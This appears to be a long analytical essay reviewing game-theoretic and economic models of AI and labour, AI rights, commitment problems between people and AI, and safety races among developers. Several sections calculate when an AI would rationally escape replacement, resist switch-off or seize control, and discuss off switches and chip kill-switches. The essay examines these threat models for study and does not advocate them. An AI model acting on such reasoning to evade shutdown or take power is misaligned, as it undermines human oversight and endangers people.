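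A second animal comparison suggests that a superintelligence might not trade with people at all, just as people don't trade with ants. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, treat Restrepo's model as a formal version of the hopeful reply that even a vastly superior party has better things to do than every small job. Ants could clean up spilled food or inspect narrow pipes, and a householder would happily give them sugar to stay out of the kitchen. Mosquitoes could have all the cattle blood they wanted in return for not biting anyone. These deals fail because people can't explain the terms to insects and insects can't promise to keep them, not because of the gap in power.

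People and AIs can already talk to one another, so on this account people are much better placed than ants. But *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay on Substack, notes that an AI may often finish a job in less time than it would take to describe the job to a person. If explaining the job takes the AI two seconds and doing it takes one, the AI does it alone, even if the person has a comparative advantage in it. Also, an ant that could talk still couldn't do most of the things people want done, and the householder could still use poison if that were cheaper than sugar.

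### What people could still sell

The economist Noah Smith, whose argument the same essay quotes at length, thinks that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every job. He argues that something, perhaps the supply of chips, will always limit the number of AIs. If an hour of computing earns £50 in drug research, nobody will use it for bookkeeping that a person would do for £30.

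This is consistent with Restrepo's ceiling, because the £50 is the price of computing, and a high price for computing means a high limit on wages. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. Since agents don't sleep, that is equivalent to roughly 140 million to 720 million full-time workers at human speed. The world has more than three billion workers, so AI labour could remain scarce, and computing expensive, for some years. But the same chips could run billions of agents on more efficient models, and if an hour of computing earns £50 and costs £1 to provide, companies have a strong incentive to build more chips. Once the least valuable hour of computing earns only £1, the bookkeeper's wage can't exceed what the machine then costs.

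Smith's reply doesn't require people to own much, but they must still be able to buy food and fuel. He accepts that AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford to eat, and he expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI or limiting its use of resources. As the essay says, his reply then depends on governments acting as he hopes, which the economics of trade does not guarantee.

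Some work is valuable because a person does it. Similarly, the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as human examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The ceiling on wages doesn't apply to such work, since no amount of computing produces a human priest. Restrepo is more sceptical. He doubts that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and he thinks enough computing can make up for most such shortcomings.

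The larger difficulty is that the buyers would need an income. They would be other people, since an AI has no obvious reason to want a human priest. If each person received £1,000 a month from property and spent a fifth of it on other people's services, each would earn £200 a month on average from providing those services. If they lost the property, they would lose the £200 too. Trade in human-made goods and services can spread income among people, but it can't replace secure property rights as the source of that income.

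Firms' need for customers does not guarantee that people will have money, either. *The economics of transformative AI* summarises a talk in which Korinek warns that an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

As long as some essential jobs still need people, the people who do them keep bargaining power that doesn't depend on property law. How long that lasts depends on what holds automation back. If computing is scarce, Restrepo expects tasks to pass to machines gradually, with total wages rising throughout. If computing is plentiful and AI lacks only the right methods, each breakthrough could automate a whole occupation at once. The last people able to do an essential job would earn very high wages until machines could do it.

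People might keep physical jobs longest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would keep an essential physical job permanently if replacing them took more computing than the world could ever have. Suppose ten million people do the job and it takes 10¹⁸ operations a second to replace each of them. Replacing them all would take 10²⁵ operations a second, or ten thousand times the capacity of today's computers. That would protect their jobs for a good while. But Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, so the protection would be permanent only if some practical limit stopped the growth of computing far below that level.

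### Living on property

The person with 10,000 joules would do better to sell the energy than to make videos with it. An AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with that energy, and if several AIs wanted it, she would get close to that many instead of two. In such an economy most people's work would waste the resources it used, but those resources would be so valuable that their owners could stop working and be rich.

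In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect roughly this. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They agree that wages would probably collapse, but point out that people also receive dividends, rent and pensions. In Qatar, migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce, and citizens live well on what the migrants produce, with minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. If AI filled the migrants' role, they think a tenfold rise in output would be a very conservative estimate. If American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

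In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns about 40 percent a year after wear and tear once the economy is fully automated, so savings of £10,000 would yield £4,000 a year. But if the economy also needs a fixed resource, investors keep building machines until the return falls to about 4 percent, or £400 a year. Much of the gain then goes to whoever owns the resource, like the landowners whose rents rose 500-fold. The kind of property people own could therefore matter as much as the amount, and shares in a chip maker might earn less than a field.

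Many people have only their wages to live on. Barnett and colleagues admit that these people might starve, though they consider the risk small in rich democracies. Social spending there has risen over the past century from less than a tenth of output to between 15 and 35 percent, even though many wealthy taxpayers opposed it. That is reasonable evidence that the rich don't control everything. However, states needed their citizens as workers and soldiers during that period, and full automation would end that need. Social spending in rich democracies would also do little for people in countries that own hardly any AI. Qatar, for example, reserves its generous benefits for its own citizens.

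The Qatari comparison depends on the workforce obeying the law. Qatar's citizens control the police, the courts and the border, and can deport migrants who cause trouble. People would need similar control over AIs that were more capable than them and far more numerous, or the AIs would need their own reasons to respect ownership. Property would make people rich, but it would also give AIs a reason to rob them. An AI gains almost nothing by robbing someone who has only her labour to sell, but if it pays her 2,000 hamburgers a day for energy she owns, it could save that whole payment by taking the energy.

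## Whether agreements survive a fast shift in power

An AI that buys energy from people could promise to keep paying for it. People can rely on the promise only if breaking it would still hurt the AI once it is much stronger. If they doubt that, they have a reason to act against it while they still can, even though peace would be better for both sides. Political scientists have long studied this problem among states because it helps to explain wars that neither side should want.

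### Why two sides fight when both could gain by settling

War destroys things, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, as in the earlier example of two AIs dividing disputed resources. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which makes it puzzling that leaders sometimes fail to agree on one.

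One reason is that governments can bluff, as they do in Martin and colleagues' model of trade and war. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The German government expected some bluster and discounted the warning, because Russia might have said the same even if it meant to back down. Fearon argues that a government usually has to do something costly to be believed, such as mobilising troops, and that doing so can raise the risk of war.

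Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that ignorance about the other side can't fully explain war. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do. In the 1930s Britain moved closer to war as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Better tools for reading an AI's goals could likewise make conflict more likely, if they revealed goals that people could not accept.

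Powell puts more weight on the commitment problem. He uses it to explain preventive wars, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptive attacks, which a state makes because striking first brings an advantage. He also uses it to explain wars over things that themselves bring power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case power can shift far and fast, and the side that gains can't credibly promise not to exploit the shift.

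### How fast is too fast

A simple model shows how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. Two sides divide an income of 1 in every period. The declining side would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner would keep the whole income from then on. Fighting a war costs the declining side *c*, paid once. Before the next period, its chance of winning falls by *D* and stays at that lower level. The discount factor is *d*. The rising side makes the offers and offers no more than it needs to prevent a war.

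To the declining side, war today is worth

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*

From the next period on, the rising side will give it only what a war would be worth by then, which is (*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The most it can get today is the whole income of 1. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d* × [(*p* − *D*)/(1 − *d*) − *c*]

The declining side attacks if war is worth more than this. Rearranging gives

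*dD*/(1 − *d*) > 1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *d*)

The left-hand side is what the declining power stands to lose by becoming weaker. On the right-hand side, 1 − *p* is the most the rising power can offer today beyond the share that the declining power's strength would justify, and *c*(1 − *d*) is what the declining power saves by delaying the cost of war for one period.

If *p* is 0.7, *d* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, the right side is 0.4 and the left side is 9*D*, so a fall in *p* of more than about 4.4 percentage points in one period is enough to cause an attack. If the fall is 10 points, war today is worth 6 to the declining side. Waiting is worth at most 5.5, which is 1 now plus 0.9 times the 5 that peace is worth from the next period, so the declining side attacks.

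Both sides would have preferred a permanent 65–35 split of the income to war. The split would be worth 6.5 to the declining side and 3.5 to the rising side, which can expect at most 3 from a war. The rising side would promise this split. But once it was stronger, it could keep the peace by paying the declining side only 50 percent, and nothing would stop it from cutting the payment.

The same total shift need not cause a war if it happens slowly. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls by 30 points over ten periods, or 3 points in each. The rising side can then keep the peace by making large payments while it is still weak, starting with 87 percent of the first period's income. If the same fall takes six periods, or 5 points in each, even all of the first period's income is not enough.

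Patience makes an attack more likely. With *p* and *c* as before, the smallest fall that causes one is:

| Discount factor | Fall in one period |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No fall is large enough |
| 0.8 | 12.5 points |
| 0.9 | 4.4 points |
| 0.95 | 1.8 points |
| 0.99 | 0.3 points |

A patient side cares a lot about what it will lose later, but the rising side can compensate it only out of today's income. In Thompson's model, patience gave a dominant AI a reason to spare people, but the same AI might attack them if it were losing power relative to them. Rapid growth has a similar effect, because if takeoff is about to multiply everyone's income, a share of the future is worth far more than anything the rising side can offer now.

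### Who would strike first

The declining side could be a state whose rival is about to build superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because of commitment problems. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a war now but expects only a 10 percent chance next period. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9 and a cost of war *c* of 1, fighting now is worth 4 to the state, and waiting is worth at most 1.

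With these figures, the state attacks if it thinks the chance of the shift is above about 17 percent. Nuclear weapons could deter it by raising the cost of war. If fighting cost it five periods' income instead of one, an attack would be worth nothing. It might then try something cheaper, such as sabotaging its rival's data centres, though this would probably only delay the rival.

The declining side could be people, as AI becomes more capable, or a particular AI, as its makers prepare to replace it. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of escaping now and will have none once its replacement arrives. With the same discount factor and cost, trying to escape is worth 2 to it, while cooperating for one last period is worth at most 1, so it would try even though it would probably fail.

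If people give an AI more computing power to satisfy its demands, they make it stronger, and it can then ask for more. Giving up high ground to an army has roughly the same effect. An agreement over money or medicine is easier to keep because it changes the balance of power less.

### The game under today's law

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask whether a change in the law could prevent a war between people and AI. They start from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company has good reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ even slightly from the company's, because a better-behaved replacement would be more valuable. That gives the AI good reason to resist, since it can't pursue its current goals if it is switched off or retrained.

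Salib and Goldstein treat people and AI as one player each. Either can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

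The result depends on a large advantage from striking first. If a lone attacker got 2,500 instead of 5,000, neither side would want to attack as long as it expected the other to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce other games. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be switched off falls short

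The law could forbid people from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, while still letting them make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under this law gets 1,500 and its owners get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and its owners prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. Neither side has a reason to change course, so the result is a kind of peace.

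This peace is odd because it depends on people exploiting the AI. If they left it alone instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them. The arrangement also works only if the AI's labour produces enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The total in the example is 5,000, which is enough. If attacks did more damage and the total were only 3,999, no version of the right could work.

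People would also be tempted to withdraw the right because it benefits the AI at their expense, and the AI knows they have this reason. If the AI is becoming stronger, people may prefer to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's alarm at the growing power of Athens made war inevitable.

### Contracts as a reason to keep the peace

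Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. People and AIs could not enforce a contract never to attack one another, because the winner of a war would control the courts. But they could make ordinary bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power.

Without enforceable contracts, a buyer and a seller each do best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return. Both expect this, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court can make whoever breaks the bargain pay damages, both keep it and each gets 3. An AI also needs property rights, because it has no reason to earn money that anyone can confiscate. It needs the right to sue because people who could damage it without legal consequences could extort whatever it earned.

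An attack could bring 5,000, but it would end the two sides' dealings for good. Each trade earns each side 3, and they can trade many times. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would do better to keep trading than to attack.

The comparison depends on how they count the AI's earnings. In their model, 5,000 is the attacker's total, so an AI that attacks after years of trade gives up everything it earned from trading. In practice, it might keep most of those earnings. Their appendix gives a three-round version of the game, in which each trade brings 4 and an attack brings 10. Trading in all three rounds brings 12. But if the AI could keep the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18.

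The value of future trade is therefore what restrains an AI at any moment. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds, but more rounds aren't always enough. An endless series of trades that bring 3 each is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will raise it. If the two sides trade once a day and discount the future only because their dealings might end, the chance of that must be below about 20 percent a year. More trade per day would relax this condition, and the payoffs are only illustrative, but some such condition always applies.

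People's declining usefulness has the same effect as impatience. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, all future trade is worth only 3,000, even to an AI that doesn't discount the future. Small repeated trades protect people only while both sides expect later trades to be about as valuable as today's. Salib and Goldstein point out one way the value of trade could fall. An AI that is short of chips may pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need AI chips to live. An AI that is short of energy would rather do the work itself, since it needs less energy for the job than people do.

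Mutual suspicion could also destroy the peace, even if both sides would gain more from peace than from war. When lasting peace is worth 5,001 to each side, each will keep the peace only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will too. When peace is worth 10,000, being 17 percent sure is enough. So if the two sides are suspicious of each other, trade has to be worth much more than the spoils of an attack to keep the peace.

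Both sides also have to need each other. In one extension of the game, people and AI depend on each other to some degree. Peace brings each of them 3,500, while attacking alone brings people 3,000 and the AI 4,000. People would prefer peace, but the AI would attack, so people attack too. With deeper dependence, peace brings each side 4,000, while attacking alone brings people 2,000 and the AI 3,000. Each side then wants peace if it can trust the other. An economy's inability to run without AI would not make it safer unless the AI also couldn't run without people.

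Trade lets peace survive a larger shift in power, but a large enough shift can still cause a war. Salib and Goldstein therefore go too far when they argue that trade avoids the Thucydides Trap because both sides gain from it. Suppose that in the model of the declining side, trade adds 0.5 to the income in each period and a war would end the trade. With the original figures, the fall in strength needed to cause an attack rises from 4.4 points to 10. Trade helps because the rising side has more to offer today, but once that side is stronger, it can keep the later gains for itself.

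If the declining side could count on 0.1 of those gains in every later period, it would tolerate a fall of up to 20 points. Competition among several AIs to buy from people might provide that amount without anyone promising it.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging evidence about people who expect to remain neighbours, but it is weaker evidence about two sides when one may soon have no use for the other.

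### Moderate power and the timing of rights

Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights covers only AIs of moderate power. People can reliably control a weaker AI, so giving it rights makes little difference to safety. A much stronger AI could defeat people while losing almost nothing, and it would have nothing to gain from trading with them. If the first AI that people considered for rights were already that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Rights can change the outcome only if an AI has a real chance of winning but would risk a great deal by fighting.

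Salib and Goldstein think this middle range is wide. An AI could ignore the damage from a war only if it could win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy the resources it wanted. But during a fast takeoff, an AI could pass through even a wide range quickly. It could also use its rights to do so, by spending its earnings on weapons, political influence or research into making itself smarter. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make things worse if they only delayed a war until the AI was certain to win. Suppose people would have an even chance of winning a war today and no chance later. Leaving aside the benefits of the years in between, rights would then be worth granting only if they were more likely than not to prevent the war.

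To reduce this danger, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would have no right to copy itself or improve its abilities without human oversight, and no general right to privacy. The law could also forbid it to buy weapons or political influence, and require it to record how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. Unlike an AI that already expects deletion, an AI with property and customers would have something to lose by breaking these rules.

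An AI's legal duties work only while people can enforce them. An AI that expected, within a month, to become too powerful for the courts to punish would care little about a fine. Paying an AI in computing power, an example from Salib and Goldstein, is risky for the same reason, since the chips could help it reach that point sooner. It would be safer to pay with something that shifted power less, though an AI might want little besides more power.

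Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before any AI reached moderate power, and would rather be too early than too late. By granting rights early, people give up the chance to take everything a weak AI produces. That sacrifice could make their peaceful intentions more believable, much as Fearon's costly signals do. But it shows only what people intend now and doesn't bind a later government that has become frightened of AI. Salib and Goldstein also expect people to override the rights if AIs do something terrible, which is reassuring for people but gives an AI less reason to rely on the rights.

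### An AI that fears the off switch

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* concludes that a misaligned AI will usually gain by seizing control. In its model, the AI earns 1 in each period, and people switch it off with probability *q* in each. With a discount factor of *d*, cooperating is worth

1/(1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

The AI can instead take over at a one-time cost of *C*. It earns nothing in the period of the takeover but is safe from then on, so a takeover is worth

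*d*/(1 − *d*) − *C*

If *d* is 0.99 and *q* is 1 percent, cooperating is worth 50.25 periods' income and a takeover is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI takes over if the cost *C* is below 48.75. A less patient AI, with *d* at 0.9, takes over only if the cost is below about 3.7, even if its risk of being switched off is 10 percent. At *d* = 0.5, a takeover isn't worthwhile even if it costs nothing and the risk is 50 percent.

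The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that people switch the AI off if its attempt fails. With *d* at 0.99, *q* at 1 percent and a cost of 10, the AI needs about a 61 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. That is still a low threshold for a very capable system, but a moderately powerful AI might not reach it.

The model also assumes that the AI earns the same with or without people, which leaves out the trade that Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on. If trade with people raised the AI's income by 97 percent, and a takeover ended that trade, the AI would do about as well by cooperating as by a takeover that cost nothing. If people also reduced the risk that they would switch it off from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, trade would need to raise its income by only about 9 percent. Trade and restraint together would therefore give the AI a much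 stronger reason to cooperate than either would alone.

The paper concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting, but this depends on holding *q* fixed while people decide whether to trust the AI. If trusting the AI meant never switching it off, *q* would be zero. Without the risk of being switched off, the AI would have no reason to attack, because cooperating would be worth 100 to it and a takeover at most 99.

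Giving up the off switch because of that result would be reckless, since an AI that also wanted people's land and energy would still have a reason to attack once it no longer feared being switched off. This gives people good reason to keep the switch, which in turn gives the AI a reason to doubt any promise not to use it.

### What could make promises hold

A partly binding promise can prevent a war. In the earlier example, the declining side's chance of winning fell by 10 points, and it expected to receive 50 percent of later income. It would have kept the peace if it could have counted on 56 percent. Safeguards that protected even a modest share of what a weaker side owns might therefore be enough.

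One safeguard is verification. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, which would give warning of a shift in power. Checking an AI's goals is much harder. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* points out that even finding the best plan for an agent with incomplete information can be computationally intractable. That is a worst-case result, and developers could make systems simpler to check. But verification only reveals violations, so someone must still be able to respond to them.

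A third party could enforce an agreement if it was strong enough and had a reason to act. An ally might threaten to punish a rising power that cut its payments, or a declining one that attacked. If such a threat raised the declining side's cost of war from 1 to 3, it would take a fall of 6.7 points, instead of 4.4, to make that side attack. But the guarantor has to keep up with the rising power. A government might be able to guarantee a contract between two companies for decades, but it could guarantee one between people and a fast-improving AI only until the AI became more powerful than the government.

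People might also keep control of something the AI would still value after it became stronger. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. They argue that this would hurt an AI more than it would hurt people, who do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. An off switch that worked only some of the time could also make an attack too risky. Both would limit how far people's bargaining power could fall. But the protection would disappear if the AI learned to make its own chips or found the switch first. A system built to destroy an industry could also do so by accident.

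AIs may be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't. If an AI rewrote its code so that it would keep a promise after becoming stronger, the code inspection that Yudkowsky suggested would solve the commitment problem directly. But people would have to understand the code and be able to tell whether another copy was running elsewhere. On the human side, a legislature can pass a law today and repeal it next year, so an AI that feared deletion would need protection that didn't depend on people's word.

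Safeguards also have to be cheap enough. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring each other forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose each side has to spend 0.15 of the income on inspection and defence in every period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the present value of that spending is 1.5 periods' income for each side. If a war would cost each side only one period's income and remove the need for safeguards, it would leave more income to divide than peace would.

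### Whether more powers make peace easier

One power's rise can have less effect when there are more powers. Suppose two powers are equally strong and one doubles its strength. Its share of their combined strength rises from 50 percent to 67. If there are ten equal powers and one doubles its strength, its share rises only from 10 percent to 18. The other nine together still hold 82 percent, so they have less reason to panic and could probably still enforce an agreement.

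The other powers have to act together, though. If a neighbour faces the rising power alone, its share of the pair's combined strength falls from 50 percent to 33 percent, just as it would in a world with only two powers. Each of the others may also hope that someone else will take on the burden of helping.

More powers also mean more relationships that can break down. The number of pairs rises from one with two powers to 45 with ten. If each pair had an independent 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, the chance of at least one war among ten powers that year would be 36 percent. Alliances could lower that figure by deterring attacks, or they could pull more powers into each war.

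*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* conjectures, without proving it, that a single AI with nothing to lose by seizing power could unsettle a group of peaceful ones. The danger seems greatest if whoever strikes first is likely to win, because the others then risk being attacked first if they wait. If they could easily contain an attack, one aggressive AI might only unite them.

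Salib and Goldstein's model treats AI as a single player. They think this may be realistic, because copies of the first very capable AI would share its goals and could act together. If there were several separate AIs, giving them rights might have an extra benefit, because an AI that held property under human law might help people defend that law against another AI. It would do so only while it expected to gain more from the law than from joining the attack.

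Newcomers are another difficulty for a world of many powers, because an agreement binds only those who make it and each new system can change the balance of power among them. If an agreement took a year to negotiate, the leading model would change about seven times in that year at the recent rate, though not every change would shift the balance of power.

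## Whether rival developers slow down for safety

For now, the firms and states that build AI decide how quickly it becomes powerful. Slowing down would give inspectors, courts and safety researchers more time, but each developer has reason to fear that a rival would keep going. Several formal models test whether self-interested developers would ever slow down together. Their results differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about what a developer gains from speed and how soon others can respond.

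### A race in which caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

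A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and winning in another team's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it already had a one-in-*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

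*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 20 percent.

Knowledge makes things worse. With *μ* still at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows everyone's |
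|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team has reason to take more risks with safety if it learns that it is weak, or that it is leading with a rival close behind. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams and building trust between them, and they see a case for keeping some capabilities secret.

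The advice assumes that teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another, so nobody can reward restraint or punish a lack of it. It also assumes that the only drawback of caution is falling behind rivals, so a team with no rivals would be perfectly safe. But real developers have customers and investors, and would earn more by moving quickly even without rivals.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

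In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh drop both assumptions. Each of their two firms can change its speed at any moment, to anything from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, at the limit of what is safe.

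A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *a*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *b*. Suppose *a* is 0.12 and *b* is 0.02, so a year of racing adds about 12 percent to a firm's own profit and takes about 2 percent off its rival's. If both race, each firm's profit grows by about 10 percent a year. If both pace and *g* is 0.5, it grows by about 5 percent. Let the firms discount future profit at a rate *r* of 0.15 a year, and let the risk beyond the safe level be a constant *h* a year. Measured in years of current profit, each firm's future is then worth

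pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

racing: 1/(*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*) = 1/(0.05 + *h*)

Pacing is better for the pair once the risk exceeds 0.05 a year, or roughly 5 percent. This comparison alone doesn't show what each firm would do, because two firms can both prefer an outcome that neither will stick to. For that, Fudenberg and Koh work out when each strategy is an equilibrium. They find two cutoffs:

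lower cutoff: (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05

upper cutoff: (1 − *g*)*a* = 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06

| Yearly risk | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing only |
| 5.5% | 9.5 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the one in the comparison for the pair. In the pacing strategy, a firm that falls behind immediately races until it catches up, so a firm that breaks away gains hardly any lead. Breaking away just turns pacing into racing, which is worth doing only if racing is better for both. Below the cutoff, with these figures, the firms race in every equilibrium that starts with them level at the edge of safety, even if they can make threats and promises based on past behaviour.

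Between the cutoffs, the firms could end up both pacing or both racing. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. Here a public commitment or a meeting of chief executives could make a difference, because each firm will pace if it believes the other will.

The upper cutoff offers less protection than it seems to, because two firms that stay exactly level might never be in a position where slowing down helps. Risk depends only on the firm in front, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, however great the danger is. A firm that is ahead can reduce it, and above 6 percent it would rather give up some of its lead for safety. Fudenberg and Koh rule out perpetual racing above that level because they require a strategy to make sense from every position, including the lead.

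Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 2 and 2.4 percent. But if capability is already well ahead of safety, pacing may come too late, because the firms would still be in danger while they waited for safety to catch up. At a risk of 5.5 percent a year, two evenly matched firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about six months. At 10 percent, they would wait up to about three years.

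These cutoffs are based on what is profitable, which can be far from what is safe, because the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. At a 4 percent annual risk of disaster, they would race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 33 percent. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down at lower levels of risk.

### A lone firm may be less cautious

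Setting *b* to 0 in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm formulas gives the case of a firm with no rival. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.06), or about 11 years of profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.03 + *h*). The lone firm prefers pacing only if the risk *h* is above 6 percent, so it races at 5.5 percent, where two rivals might pace.

When two firms advance together, each loses part of its gain to the other's progress. A lone firm keeps the whole gain, so it gives up more by slowing down. Removing rivals therefore doesn't by itself make a firm cautious. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a merger removes the only reason to take risks, but in this model the merged firm still profits from speed. It would have the advantage of not needing to watch or trust anyone, but someone would still have to make it care about more than its own profits.

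Rivalry also has different effects in the two models. Suppose *b* rises to 0.08, so most of one firm's gain comes at the other's expense. The lower cutoff falls to 2 percent because racing now brings the two firms little combined benefit, while the upper cutoff stays at 6 percent. Both pacing and getting stuck in a race that both firms regret become possible at lower levels of risk.

### What hidden models change

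So far the model has assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers use their best models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag of *L* years before a firm's progress becomes visible. A firm that starts racing can then build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both firms are at top speed.

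With the original figures and a risk of 5.1 percent, pacing holds only if the lag is about a year or less. At 5.5 percent, it holds with a lag of up to nearly seven years. The lags can be this long because the firms in this example hardly hurt each other. If *b* is 0.08 and the risk is 2.1 percent, again just above the lower cutoff, a lag of more than ten weeks ends pacing.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, for whom secrecy is often safer. But their teams can use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a rival breaks away. Developers might be able to respond to rivals without taking much more risk themselves if an inspector reported whether each firm was keeping to the agreed pace, but not how capable its models were.

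The extension also assumes that a hidden model can do no harm before its release. This is too optimistic, because a model can escape control or attack other systems during testing, when secrecy would hide the danger as well as the developer's lead.

### When coming first is the prize

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can always catch up with a leader that waits, and no single moment decides who controls the future. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), instead assumes that exactly one of two countries will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

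The country that finishes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance *x* of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

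A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.2, that is 24. One country's payoffs are then:

| Shared cost | Both keep to baseline | Both accelerate | It accelerates alone | It keeps to baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 60 | 50 | 74 | 26 |
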